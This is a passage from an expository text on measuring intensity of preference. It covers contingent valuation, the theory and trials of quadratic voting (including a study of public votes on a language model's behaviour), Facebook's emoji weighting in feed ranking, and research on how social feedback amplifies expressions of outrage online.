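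Their explanation is that people picture a typical example, perhaps an exhausted bird covered in black oil, and offer a sum that expresses how they feel about it. The number of birds barely affects the picture. It affects the answers when people see several quantities side by side, but even then they seem to add it as one more consideration, when they should multiply the value of each bird by it.

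Stated payments still carry some information, since rankings of 37 public issues by average payment and by average rated importance had a correlation of 0.76. But both measures can change once people make comparisons. In one study, people rated the importance of two issues, one after the other, on a scale from 0 to 6. When rated first, damage to coral reefs scored 3.78 and a rise in bone marrow cancer among the elderly scored 3.24. When rated second, after people had seen the other issue, the cancer scored 4.26 and the reefs 3.62. Someone's importance rating of one issue in isolation may therefore not be the judgment they would reach on reflection.

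### Economists' replies

Some economists who defend contingent valuation blame the bird survey's design. The questionnaires also described the deaths as a share of the whole bird population, from much less than 1% to about 2%, so a reader could reasonably have seen all three losses as small. Richard Carson and Robert Mitchell, two leading defenders of the method, argued more generally that poor technique produces such results. They described another survey in which offers did rise with the size of the risk, but only about fourfold. People offered $3.78 to remove a small risk from chlorinated drinking water and $15.23 to remove one about 600 times larger.

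Others argued from ordinary economics that someone who has paid to save one lake has less money left, and may care less about the next lake because the first can partly replace it. Kahneman and colleagues reply that the sums are too small to strain most budgets, and that reminding people of their spending limits or of other lakes hardly changes their answers. They add that if cleaning a few lakes satisfied the public's wish for clean lakes, polluters could safely ruin the rest.

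Michael Hanemann defended asking people whether they would vote for a measure that would cost their household a stated amount, instead of asking them to name a sum. This resembles a real referendum, and the answers often predict votes fairly well. But the stated amount also influences people. In one experiment, those who first considered paying $5 to save 50,000 seabirds a year then offered $20 on average, while those who first considered $400 offered $143. Average payments estimated from yes-or-no questions were also two to four times as high as those from open questions, depending on the statistical method.

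Kevin Boyle, who co-wrote the bird study, gave a more sympathetic account of the method in his foreword to the 2010 edition of Desvousges and colleagues. He pointed out that shoppers can compare products and prices, but each person in the bird survey saw only one number of birds. Researchers have since moved towards *choice experiments*, in which people choose between options with different amounts of environmental damage and different costs. People's answers in these experiments are more sensitive to quantity, but Boyle warned that they may overstate what people would really pay even more than answers to the older surveys do. A review of 28 studies that compared hypothetical with actual payments had found a median overstatement of 35%.

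Boyle's defence works best for surveys that let people compare. It doesn't remove the doubt about a sum that someone names for a single cause, or about what chatbot users say they would pay for a better answer. Kahneman and colleagues suggested building a scale from a few benchmark cases of environmental damage, with dollar values that experts and politicians had agreed on in advance. Members of the public would then place a new oil spill on this scale, and experts would help account for things people tend to neglect, such as how many birds had died.

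## Quadratic voting in legislatures and surveys

People who name a sum in a survey don't have to pay it, so they can name a large one as easily as a small one. Once the sums decide something, everyone has a reason to inflate them. In the earlier town vote, the sixty residents with little to gain could win by tripling their numbers. The other forty would then have reason to exaggerate too, and soon everyone would write the highest number on the form. The town could still tell which side each person was on, as it can from an ordinary ballot, but not how much anyone cared.

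In *quadratic voting*, which the economist Glen Weyl proposed in 2012, people pay to show how strongly they feel. They may cast as many votes as they like for or against a proposal, but n votes cost n² dollars, so one vote costs $1, two cost $4 and three cost $9. The money isn't lost, unlike the time people spend on meetings and protests to show politicians that they care. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which the organisers split each person's payment equally among the other voters.

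### Why the price is squared

Suppose a city is deciding whether to build a bicycle lane. The lane is worth $800 to Ines, and she thinks each extra vote has a 1 in 100 chance of changing the result, so a vote is worth $8 to her. Her fourth vote raises her bill from $9 to $16, and she buys it because the extra $7 is less than the vote is worth to her. A fifth vote would cost another $9, so she stops at four. Her neighbour Paul would give $200 to stop the lane, so at the same odds a vote is worth $2 to him. His first vote costs $1 and his second would cost another $3, so he buys one. Ines cares four times as much as Paul and casts four times as many votes.

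In general, someone who already has n votes pays (n + 1)² − n² = 2n + 1 for the next one, or about 2n. If the issue is worth v to a voter and each vote has a chance p of swaying it, the voter keeps buying until 2n = pv, which gives

$$n = \frac{pv}{2}$$

If p is the same for everyone, each person casts votes in proportion to v, and the side with the larger total value wins. In the town example, each of the forty opponents would cast three times as many votes as each of the sixty supporters, and the policy would lose by 120 to 60.

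Voters no longer gain by exaggerating. If Paul bought four votes, he would spend $16 on votes that are worth $8 to him. Other prices don't keep votes proportional to how much people care. At a flat $5 per vote, Ines would buy as many as she could afford and Paul would buy none. If n votes cost n³, the next vote would cost about 3n², so someone who cared four times as much would cast only twice as many votes. Georgescu and colleagues credit Steven Lalley and Weyl with proving that only a quadratic price makes the side with the larger total value win, provided voters agree on the chance that an extra vote will matter.

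That proviso is a strong one, because the chance depends on how everybody else votes. In *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (2014), Lalley and Weyl therefore studied what happens when voters work out that chance for themselves. Their proof covers a single yes-or-no question in a large electorate. Voters know how much the question is worth to them, but not to anyone else. Their values are independent draws from one distribution, which everybody knows, and they weigh the result against the money they spend. An equilibrium is a situation where nobody would gain by changing only their own votes. If supporters and opponents balance on average, votes in any equilibrium are nearly proportional to value. The expected loss of welfare shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows, and Lalley and Weyl conjecture that doubling the number of voters halves it. If one side is ahead on average, the people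 with the most extreme values may cast votes out of proportion to those values. Casella and Sanchez note in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences* that the result still becomes efficient as the electorate grows.

Real electorates are unlikely to meet all these conditions. Neighbours, colleagues and party members influence one another, so their values aren't independent. Few people could estimate p, and in a large election it would be tiny. If p were one in a million, a vote on a question worth $800 to the voter would be worth less than a tenth of a cent. Someone who spent $100 for the satisfaction of taking a stand could outvote a great many people who voted according to this calculation.

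### From money to credits

The value v in this derivation is a sum of money. Adding up these values treats a dollar as worth the same to everyone, which is the kind of comparison between people that Robbins said economics could not justify. Suppose ten rich residents would each pay $1,000 for a policy and ninety poorer ones would each pay $50 to stop it. The policy passes under quadratic voting, since $10,000 is more than $4,500, though majority rule would reject it. But if a dollar matters ten times as much to the poorer residents, their combined loss is four and a half times the rich residents' gain.

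The philosopher Ben Laurence and the economist Itai Sher made this objection in 2017. They accepted that quadratic voting does better than majority rule by utilitarian standards if people's preferences are unrelated to their wealth, but argued that majority rule may do better if rich and poor want different things. They also thought efficiency was too narrow a test, because a voting system has to be legitimate in the eyes of the people who live under its decisions. They doubted that any system of buying votes could be legitimate in a society with large differences in wealth.

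Defenders of quadratic voting reply that the squared price reduces the advantage of money, because someone who spends 100 times as much gets only 10 times as many votes. Eric Posner and Weyl's *Voting Squared* (2015) also argues that democracies' existing safeguards for minorities, such as supermajority rules and court-protected rights, cause problems like gridlock and corruption. This is a fair criticism of the alternatives, but it doesn't help the ninety residents.

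A more direct reply is to take money out. Posner and Nicholas Stephanopoulos proposed in 2017 that every voter should get the same number of artificial credits to divide between several issues. The squared price stays the same. Credits have no other use, so the only cost of a vote on one issue is having fewer votes on the others. Casella and Sanchez work out what a voter should then do. With a budget of B credits, and the same chance that a vote will matter on every issue, the best number of votes on issue k is

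$$n_k = \sqrt{B}\,\frac{v_k}{\sqrt{v_1^2 + v_2^2 + \dots + v_K^2}}$$

The denominator measures how much the voter cares about all K issues together. If every value doubles, the numerator and denominator both double, so the votes don't change. Credits therefore show what a person cares about most, but not whether that person cares more than someone else. Rescaling everybody's scores to an equal spread has the same strength and weakness.

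Suppose three residents each have 100 credits to spend on a library, a bus route and a playground. The table shows how much each issue is worth to each resident, on a scale we assume is comparable between people, and the votes they would cast, rounded to whole numbers.

| | Library | Bus route | Playground | Credits spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | worth 90, 9 votes | worth 40, 4 votes | worth 10, 1 vote | 81 + 16 + 1 = 98 |
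| Omar | worth 1, 1 vote | worth 4, 4 votes | worth 9, 9 votes | 1 + 16 + 81 = 98 |
| Leo | worth 5, 10 votes | worth 0, 0 votes | worth 0, 0 votes | 100 |

If Maya and Omar disagree about everything and nobody else votes, she wins the library by 9 to 1 and he wins the playground by 9 to 1. This seems a reasonable bargain, and Maya gives up little. But they tie on the bus route, which matters ten times as much to her. If Leo opposes Maya on the library and Omar doesn't vote on it, Leo wins by 10 to 9, although the library is worth 90 to her and 5 to him. He can put more votes on it because he cares about nothing else on the list.

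Casella and Sanchez point out that credits still produce the highest total welfare if everyone has roughly the same total strength of feeling across the issues, which is more plausible when a vote covers many issues. The list of issues also affects the result. If the town added a fourth issue worth 90 to Maya, she would cut her votes on the library from nine to about seven, even though she cared about the library as much as before.

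### Budget bills in Colorado

In spring 2019, more than 100 bills awaiting funding in the Colorado legislature would together have cost over $120 million, but budget writers had set aside about $40 million. The Colorado Sun (2019) reported how Democrats in the state's House of Representatives chose among the bills, a decision party leaders had usually made. In 2018 Chris Hansen, a Democratic representative, had tried giving each colleague 15 votes for the 15 bills that most deserved funding, but this produced a "big blob" of bills with similar totals. Lawmakers could pick their top 15 bills but couldn't show that one mattered more than the other 14.

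A friend from graduate school put Hansen in touch with Weyl, and in 2019 the House Democrats voted on bills with tokens, where the number of tokens needed was the square of the number of votes cast on a bill. The ballots were anonymous, and a computer program did the arithmetic. Bloomberg Businessweek's *A New Way of Voting That Makes Zealotry Expensive* gives the example of a 100-token budget, which is enough for ten votes on one bill.

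Senate Bill 85, on the pay gap between women and men, came first. Health care bills took five of the top ten places. Hansen said the vote gave "a better signal with less noise", and that members had cast some extra votes for their own bills without putting everything into them. After combining the House list with one from the Senate, Democrats funded more than 40 bills, partly by cutting the cost of lower priorities.

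It is hard to tell how much the voting method contributed. Hansen thought many of the bills would have received money under any procedure. Leaders also funded some bills that had ranked low, including one to modernise sales tax collection. Senate Democrats ranked their favourite bills instead, and Rachel Zenzinger, Hansen's counterpart there, thought this led to a similar outcome with less trouble. Nobody had a separate measure of what the lawmakers wanted, so nobody could check which list matched it better.

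Two of the session's most significant proposals, on legalising sports betting and on ending taxpayer refunds, received few votes. According to Hansen, members saved their tokens because they knew these would go ahead anyway. If he was right, they behaved as the formula predicts, since a vote is worth the value of the issue times the chance of swaying it. But a low total could then mean either that lawmakers didn't care about a bill or that they expected it to pass, so ranking bills by their totals would understate the importance of those that everyone took for granted.

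Colorado's executive branch used quadratic voting for some decisions in 2020. RadicalxChange, a foundation that Weyl helped to launch, acknowledges in *Quadratic Voting in Colorado 2020* that the governor's office did not adopt all the results.

Hansen had valued secret ballots in the legislature because they let members vote without pressure from colleagues. A conservative group sued, and in January 2024 Judge David Goldberg ruled that the ballots broke the state's open meetings law, The Colorado Sun reported. He said the public could not hold representatives accountable without knowing how they had voted, but he allowed quadratic voting if lawmakers published their votes. That April, Democrats instead published the results of an optional survey, with each lawmaker's name beside the bills he or she had put first, according to KUNC's *Colorado Democrats eliminate secrecy from bill ranking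 survey and reveal spending priorities* (2024). Publishing the answers makes lawmakers accountable, but it also gives them a reason to list the bills their supporters want listed.

### Four California propositions

Casella and Sanchez tested quadratic voting alongside a simpler method called *storable votes*. Storable votes also gives people an equal budget to divide between issues, but five votes on one issue use up no more of it than one vote on each of five issues. In a large electorate, a voter's best strategy under this rule is to put all their spare votes on one issue, so Casella and Sanchez gave people one ordinary vote on each issue and one bonus vote to place where they liked.

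In May 2016 they recruited 647 Californians online and asked how they would vote on four measures that campaigners were preparing for the November ballot. The measures concerned bilingual education, immigration checks by police, teachers' job security and public votes on large infrastructure bonds. Each person also divided 100 points between the four according to how important they were. Half the group then used storable votes, and the other half used a simplified form of quadratic voting with four choices:

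| Choice | Votes | Weight of each vote | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Green | 3 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Yellow | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Red | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Concentrating on fewer measures makes each vote stronger but lowers the total voting strength, as happens with a squared price. To make the choice matter, the researchers promised $250 to an organisation working for any measure that passed.

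Every measure had the same result as under majority rule, though immigration checks failed in the quadratic group by only 124.6 to 124.4. To find out how often the methods would produce different results, Casella and Sanchez drew 10,000 simulated electorates from each group's answers, under several assumptions about how people vote. On average, at least one minority won in 30% of the quadratic simulations and 35% of those with storable votes.

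They then compared welfare on a scale from 0%, the result of a coin toss, to 100%, where the side with more points wins every measure. Quadratic voting reached 98%, against 94% for majority rule with the same people. Storable votes reached 85%, against 71% for majority rule in the storable votes group, where there was more room for improvement. None of these differences in average welfare was statistically significant. When simulated voters behaved like the real participants, a minority won in some of the quadratic voting simulations, and 36% of those simulations had lower welfare than majority rule would have given.

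One reason is that participants concentrated their votes too much. Forty per cent chose the single red vote, but only 24% should have done so given the points they had assigned. Casella and Sanchez found that quadratic voting worked better in their data when they added ordinary votes, which pulled the results towards majority rule.

The welfare measure also has the limitation that Maya and Leo illustrate. Everybody had 100 points, so a person who was almost indifferent to all four ballot measures counted as much as a person whose family might face deportation under one of them. The experiment can show that quadratic voting respects people's priorities, but not that the winning minorities had more at stake than the majorities they defeated.

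### Surveys with a limited budget

Most tests of quadratic voting have used it to measure opinions, with no decision attached. In *Quadratic voting in the wild* (2017), Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues asked registered American voters about ten proposals, including background checks for gun buyers, a ban on abortion and a higher minimum wage. One group of 1,095 people used a seven-point scale from "very strongly against" to "very strongly in favor". A second group of 1,048 divided 100 credits among the proposals, and a third of 1,055 did both.

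People with credits thought about their answers for longer and revised about 35% of them, compared with 8% on the rating scale. Among people who used both methods, 13% gave the strongest possible rating to at least eight of the ten proposals, while only 7% cast three or more votes on that many. On most issues, the answers given with credits were also closer to a bell curve, with fewer people at the ends. But the budget makes this almost inevitable. Casting three votes on each of ten proposals uses 90 credits and casting four on each would use 160, so nobody could take an extreme position on everything. The change therefore doesn't show that Americans are less divided than ratings suggest.

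The more useful result came at the end, when everyone could tick the issues on which they wanted information about taking action. People who gave a proposal the top rating ticked its box 42% of the time, and those who cast three or more votes in favour did so 43% of the time. Within the second group, however, people who cast exactly three votes were less likely to tick the box than those who had given the top rating, and people who cast four or more were more likely to. Voting with credits therefore distinguished between people whom the rating scale grouped together. But ticking a box takes little effort, and some people seem to have cast votes on issues they felt neutral about just to use up their credits.

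Cheng and colleagues (2021) at the Crowd Dynamics Lab tested how well ratings and quadratic votes matched people's donations. Participants used one of the two methods to say how much support various social causes deserved, then decided how much of a possible $35 lottery prize they would donate to a charity for each cause. The quadratic votes matched the donations significantly better than the ratings did, especially when people had a medium or large budget of credits. In a preliminary follow-up, the advantage disappeared when each vote took the same number of credits, and also when people had no budget limit. But the donation task also asked people to divide a fixed sum between causes, so a method that makes them divide a fixed number of credits would probably match it better even if both methods measured their feelings equally well.

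### Asking how important an issue is

A much simpler improvement on ratings is to ask people how important each issue is to them. Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024), in *Who cares?*, tested whether rationed votes do better than that. They surveyed 3,551 people from a panel designed to represent the American population, again on ten issues, and assigned each person at random to one of three methods:

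- Ratings, in which people said whether they favoured or opposed a policy, and whether they did so a great deal, moderately or a little.
- Ratings followed by a question about how personally important the issue was, from "not at all" to "extremely". The researchers multiplied the two answers together.
- Quadratic votes, with 100 credits for the ten issues.

Respondents could then act on their views by giving part of a possible $100 prize to a group campaigning for or against gun control or immigration. About four months later, the researchers invited some of them back to write to senators about bills on abortion and the minimum wage. These participants could also reduce a gift to a stranger who, they were told, had supported immigration and opposed gun control. The donations never reached the campaign groups because the researchers discovered too late that tax rules forbade it, but respondents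 had believed the donations were real when they made their choices.

Ratings alone did reasonably well, as people with stronger ratings did more to support their side on all six measures of behaviour. Cavaillé and colleagues compared the methods by how much behaviour differed between the bottom and the top of each scale. Adding the importance question widened this gap by at most 50% in the four later tasks, and the improvement was not statistically distinguishable from zero on any of the six measures. With quadratic votes, the gap was at least twice as large as with ratings in the later tasks, and it was significantly larger for both kinds of donation. The later tasks involved fewer people, and the researchers could not rule out that quadratic votes and the importance question worked equally well in those tasks.

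However, the top of each scale contains different kinds of people. Many respondents give the highest rating, but few spend 49 credits to cast seven votes on one issue. Picking out these few enthusiasts is useful, but the wider gap doesn't mean that quadratic votes predict an ordinary respondent's behaviour twice as accurately. Cavaillé and colleagues also report that the noise in the estimates grew along with the signal.

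Quadratic votes helped most where party loyalty pushes people towards the same answer. A Democrat who cares little about abortion may still give abortion rights the top rating, because that is what Democrats support. Under quadratic voting, showing loyalty this way leaves fewer credits for issues the person cares about more. Quadratic votes also made it easier to see who had a stake in an issue. Nearly everyone strongly favoured equal pay for women and men on the rating scale, but the share of women rose steadily with the number of quadratic votes cast for it.

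Despite these advantages, about 6% of people dropped out of the quadratic survey, compared with 1% for the other methods, and respondents had to watch a 90-second video first. Cavaillé and colleagues suggest that ratings with an importance question may be enough for less politically charged issues. Even with better data, politicians may not act differently. Bassetti, Chen and Dias's *Does Quadratic Voting for Survey Research Improve Policy-Making and Decision Outcomes?* reports a small trial in Brisbane in which councillors' votes followed residents' opinions about equally closely whether the councillors had seen ratings or quadratic votes.

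Respondents in these surveys had little reason to exaggerate strategically, since no policy depended on their answers. The budget probably helped instead by making people compare issues before answering. Comparison also changed people's judgments about punitive damages and about coral reefs and cancer. We can't tell from these surveys whether the quadratic rule would keep people honest when they could gain by exaggerating.

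They also tested each method against what people do, which shows how well it measures preference strength. The importance question asked what mattered to the respondent personally, which Cavaillé and colleagues note is different from what matters for the country. The tenant who would outbid her neighbours for a parking space might well spend her credits on parking and none on the fire doors.

### Voting on a language model's behaviour

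In *Aligning AI with Public Values*, Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2025) used quadratic voting to ask the public how a language model should change. They showed 114 Americans a summary that OpenAI's GPT-4 had produced from video of a 2020 presidential debate. Participants discussed the summary with a chatbot and then with one another, before dividing tokens between keeping the model as it was, giving more specific facts, adding a way for users to give feedback, and analysing the speakers' emotions.

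The researchers compared quadratic voting with *weighted voting*, in which each token counts as one vote. In half the groups, everyone had the same number of tokens. In the others, a fifth of the participants held four fifths of the tokens, to imitate the influence of early users. Each privileged participant had 16 times as many tokens as an ordinary one, which under quadratic voting gives only four times as many votes on a single option. If everyone put all their tokens on one option, the privileged fifth would have 80% of the votes under weighted voting and 50% under quadratic voting.

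Under all four arrangements, participants gave the most tokens to more specific facts, between 33% and 43% on average, and the second most to analysing emotions. The voting method had more effect on what people thought of the process. Participants who used quadratic voting worried less about unexpected outcomes, especially when everyone had equal tokens. Yet average satisfaction was close to 4 out of 5 in every group, and slightly lower in the group with quadratic voting and equal tokens than in the others. Each group had fewer than 31 people, so small differences like this mean little. Some participants also doubted that developers would act on the result.

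### Fanatics and coalitions

The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Posner quotes in *Quadratic Voting*, objects to the method's aim. He wrote that "I am more fearful of the intense preferences of minorities than not", and worried that a new route to power would encourage such preferences. If people know that intensity wins votes, movements have a reason to cultivate it, as Louis did with his taste for claret.

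Matt Prewitt, the president of RadicalxChange, told The Colorado Sun in 2019 that quadratic voting "basically imposes a cost on fanaticism". Someone with 25 tokens can cast one vote on each of 25 bills or five votes on one, so a single-minded voter has less influence overall. This reply works for people who care about several things and get carried away by one, but not for Leo, who loses nothing he values by spending all his credits on the library. Under majority rule, he and Maya would each have had one vote on it.

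A better reply to Cowen is that intense minorities already have power if they have time and money to spend, as Hill's model of elections explains. Equal credits would at least give everyone the same budget. One-off surveys can't show whether they would also make people more fanatical over the years.

Georgescu and colleagues consider collusion the most worrying weakness. Because each extra vote costs more than the last, a group can save money by splitting its votes among its members. Suppose Rosa would buy ten votes for a library and Sam ten for a bus route, each paying $100. If they both cast five votes for each project, the totals stay the same and each pays only $50. They might use the savings to buy more votes. If they had 100 credits each instead of money, they could both cast seven votes for each project, for a total of 14 per project instead of ten. Fake accounts have a similar effect,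 since ten votes cost $100 from one account but only $10 in total from ten accounts casting one vote each.

Weyl found quadratic voting to be somewhat robust against certain kinds of collusion and fraud. Not every group can agree on a deal, because some members may have to pay more so that others can pay less. Rosa and Sam both gain from trading votes, but each would gain more by breaking the deal. Rosa doesn't care about the bus route, so once Sam has promised his votes for the library, she would rather use her own votes for the library too. With a secret ballot, Sam wouldn't know. If Colorado's lawmakers went back to quadratic voting, they would have to publish their ballots, so Sam could check whether Rosa had kept her promise.

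## Facebook's extra weight for emoji reactions, 2017 to 2020

Showing stronger feeling on Facebook takes one more tap, whereas in quadratic voting people have to give something up to do it. In February 2016 the company added five emojis to its like button: "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry". From 2017 it counted each of them as five likes when deciding which posts to show. The details became public in 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed internal documents to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, used the documents to reconstruct the weights' history for the Washington Post.

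### How the feed ranked posts

Each time a user refreshed the News Feed, Facebook's software gave every available post a score and put the highest scores at the top. It could draw on more than 10,000 signals to predict how likely a post was to get a like, an emoji, a comment or a share. In simplified form, it multiplied each likelihood p by a weight w and added up the results:

$$S = w_1p_1 + w_2p_2 + \dots + w_Kp_K$$

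Suppose the software has to choose between a friend's garden photos and an article about a politician's insult. The table shows the responses it predicts if each post appears 100 times. A like counts for 1 point and a comment for 30.

| | Garden photos | Politician's insult |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 20 | 8 |
| Emojis | 2 "love" | 10 "angry" |
| Comments | 1 | 1 |
| Score if every emoji counts for 1 | 20 + 2 + 30 = 52 | 8 + 10 + 30 = 48 |
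| Score if every emoji counts for 5 | 20 + 10 + 30 = 60 | 8 + 50 + 30 = 88 |
| Score if "love" counts for 2 and "angry" for 0 | 20 + 4 + 30 = 54 | 8 + 0 + 30 = 38 |

Raising the weight from one to five moves the article with the insult from second place to first, even though people's reactions to both posts stay the same. The last row uses the emoji weights that Facebook adopted in September 2020, which return the garden photos to first place. But if one more reader in a hundred left an angry comment under the article, its score would rise to 68 and it would rank first again.

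Every reaction in this formula counts in favour of showing the post, whereas a quadratic vote can be for or against something. An angry face could mean that the user wants more people to hear about an insult, or that the user never wants to see such an article again. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, once told a user that the angry face could express dislike, but as Merrill and Oremus point out, clicking it would have made Facebook show similar posts more often.

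### From five points to zero

Facebook introduced the extra weight when people were posting and talking to each other less on the site. Its staff reasoned that a post had made a stronger impression if someone took the extra step of choosing an emoji. But the company also tended to put high weights on new features it wanted people to use, such as live video, which could count for up to 600 times as much as other posts. The weight of five therefore reflected Facebook's plans for its product as well as a guess about users' feelings. In public, the company said only that emojis counted "a little more than likes".

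In late 2017 a Facebook employee asked colleagues whether the extra weight for emoji reactions would give the feed "a higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content". The employee wrote that a post about buying a coffee might get a few likes from friends, while one headed "Steve Bannon Punches Hillary" would probably draw angry emojis and spread much further. Colleagues agreed that this was possible.

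The weight stayed at 5 when Facebook reorganized the feed in January 2018 around *meaningful social interactions*, a measure meant to favour exchanges between friends and family. According to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, the company chose the points in little over a month. A like earned 1 point, an emoji or a reshare without added text earned 5, and a comment of reasonable length earned 30. Facebook then multiplied the total by a factor for how close the people were, such as 0.5 if their only connection was a shared group and 0.3 if they were strangers.

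To set these numbers, Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful. Respondents cared more about who had interacted with them than about how. Many put little value on having their posts reshared, but a bare reshare still earned as many points as an emoji reaction. Facebook also ran experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts the people who wrote them would write. A comment's 30 points therefore partly measured how well comments kept people posting, rather than how much the commenter cared.

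Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that the change slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Users found posts from people close to them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But when Facebook surveyed users that summer, many felt their feeds had got worse.

Later in 2018 Facebook cut the weight of every emoji to four. In 2019 its data scientists found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on political and health misinformation, toxic political posts and low-quality news. "Haha" and "wow" were also more common on these posts. Employees proposed lower weights for all three reactions, but managers dropped the plan at the last minute. A staff member later wrote that Facebook had chosen caution "by not trying to distinguish different reaction types and hence different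 emotions".

Facebook had other ways to hold back harmful posts, but high scores could make them ineffective. The software could halve the score of a post it classified as bad. An average post scored a few hundred, so halving its score usually pushed it far down the feed. In 2019, however, a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion, which was high enough to keep a post at the top of the feed even after its score was halved.

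In 2020, Facebook's researchers found more evidence against the weights. People disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts, even from friends. The more "haha" reactions a political post received, the less likely its viewers were to consider it trustworthy, important or good for their community, yet "haha" was the most common emoji on political posts. The formula had been rewarding expressed intensity, which in this case went with lower judged importance.

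Facebook cut all the emojis to 1.5 points that year. In September it set "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. Metz quotes a planning document in which employees asked the communications department whether a weight of zero or 0.5 for "angry" would be more "externally defendable", so Facebook chose the final number partly for public relations reasons.

According to Merrill and Oremus, the company's data scientists found that after Facebook stopped rewarding the angry emoji, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook stayed the same. The article gives no figures for these reductions. Facebook also changed several other signals at about the same time. For instance, it stopped counting single-character comments after people had learned to type "." under a post, which counted as much as 15 likes. The change to the angry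 emoji may therefore not explain all of the reductions.

### Was an emoji a reasonable sign of caring?

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the Post's headline implied that Facebook had singled out anger, when all five emojis had the same weight. Anger was also the rarest of the five. According to a 2020 document, users left 63 billion likes, 11 billion "love" reactions and 429 million angry ones per week. At five points each, "love" would have contributed 55 billion points and anger about 2 billion. The Cato Institute added that a less common emoji gives Facebook more information about a user's interest than the default like does.

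The extra weight makes sense for comparing one person's reactions with each other. Someone who usually taps "like" but picks a heart for a friend's wedding photos probably cares more about the wedding. Comparing different people is harder. If Dana gives everything a heart and Emil only ever uses the like button, Dana's clicks count five times as much as his, even if they enjoy the same posts equally. The same problem arose with the two mock jurors who agreed about outrage but used different dollar ranges. The extra tap needed for an emoji does little to screen out mild feelings, because it takes so little effort.

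The weekly totals also don't show which posts received the reactions. The feed ranks individual posts, so a rare reaction can have a large effect on the few posts that attract most of it. This is how the angry emoji could have so little effect on overall activity and still push misinformation up the feed.

One Facebook employee defended anger as a "core human emotion", and another pointed out that posts that make people angry might be essential to protest movements against corrupt governments. With a weight of zero, an angry reaction to news of a stolen election doesn't count as evidence that the news matters, while a heart on a holiday photo still adds two points. Choosing that weight is also a judgment about which emotions deserve influence, one that Facebook's managers had hesitated to make. Facebook could have relied less on such judgments by asking people which posts they wanted to see,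 as researchers later did in an audit of Twitter.

### What politicians learned to post

In April 2019, Facebook researchers reported what European political parties had told them about the previous year's ranking change. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new algorithm. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Hagey and Horwitz quote the researchers' report: "They claim that they 'try not to', but ultimately 'you use what works.'"

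Parties have a reason to blame an algorithm for their own attacks, and outside data support only part of their account. Dominik Batorski, a founder of the analytics firm Sotrender, analyzed Polish parties' public posts (Stars and Stripes, 2021). He found that negative posts became more likely to be widely shared after 2018, whereas a mix of positive and negative posts had done well before. But Civic Platform, one of the two largest parties, had already turned more negative in 2015, when it lost elections, and the main page of its rival, Law and Justice, became more positive after 2018. The analysis covered only official pages, and Polish parties made many of their attacks elsewhere.

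The parties also complained mainly about the reward for reshares, so their experience provides little evidence about the emoji weight on its own. It also doesn't show that Facebook made whole countries more divided. Facebook argued in a memo to its staff, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, that polarization in the United States had been growing for decades before social media existed, and had fallen in some countries where many people use it. That is a reasonable answer to the claim that Facebook is the main cause of polarization, but it doesn't address the parties' narrower complaint that attacks spread further than policy.

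Ranking changes can also shift influence between political parties. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a comparison of local American party pages on Facebook and Twitter. By autumn 2018, engagement with Republican pages had risen significantly on Facebook but not on Twitter. The researchers thought the new ranking might have doubled how often Republican posts were shared relative to Democratic ones, but they couldn't establish the cause without seeing the algorithm.

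### How likes teach outrage

Ordinary users respond to rewards too. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues studied 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users. About half of the users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court. The rest, less politically engaged, had tweeted about a passenger United Airlines had forcibly removed from a plane. The researchers trained a program on 26,000 hand-labelled tweets to recognize moral outrage, then tested whether likes and shares for outrage one day predicted more outrage the next.

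Twitter users who got more likes and shares than usual for an outraged tweet tended to express slightly more outrage afterward. If a user who normally got five likes and shares per tweet got ten for an outraged one, the model predicted 2% to 3% more outrage on the next day they tweeted. The estimate took into account how often people tweeted, how many followers they had and how much feedback their other tweets received. Brady and colleagues argue that such small effects can add up over time, and that politicians with many followers may see much larger jumps in feedback. Tweet histories alone can't prove that the likes and shares caused the outrage.

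Two experiments with 120 people each tested the cause directly. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets on an imitation social network, then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one, with an incentive to collect likes. In the first experiment, outrage earned more likes on average, and people chose it more often over time. The odds that people would begin with an outraged tweet were about five to one when nine of the 12 tweets they had read expressed outrage, whereas most people began with a neutral tweet when all 12 were neutral.

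In the second experiment, some participants got more likes for neutral tweets, and they learned to post those instead. People can therefore learn restraint as well as outrage from likes, depending on what a network rewards. Participants had been told to collect likes, so the experiments are better evidence of how quickly people can learn what gets likes than of how much they would change their tone without that instruction. Brady and colleagues also stress that they measured only expressions of outrage, and a user may post more angrily over time without feeling angrier.

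Readers may misjudge how strongly a writer feels. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (2023), Brady, Luo and colleagues asked Twitter users how outraged they were when they wrote messages they had just posted, then asked other people to judge the users' outrage from the same messages. These observers consistently rated the users as more outraged than the users said they were. Some users may have played down their feelings when asked, and the study wasn't designed to show how much of the gap came from what users did and how much from observers misreading them.

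In later experiments, people who saw a feed full of messages whose outrage observers tended to overestimate thought the whole network was angrier. Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, found that the data files for the first three of the five studies accidentally duplicated some observations. Correcting the error did not change the findings. In the fourth study, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in perceived collective outrage between the two groups ran from 2.09 to 2.51. People who saw the more misleading feed also considered outrage more socially appropriate, which gives them a reason to express more of it regardless of what they feel.

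## What Twitter's ranking selected and what users said they wanted

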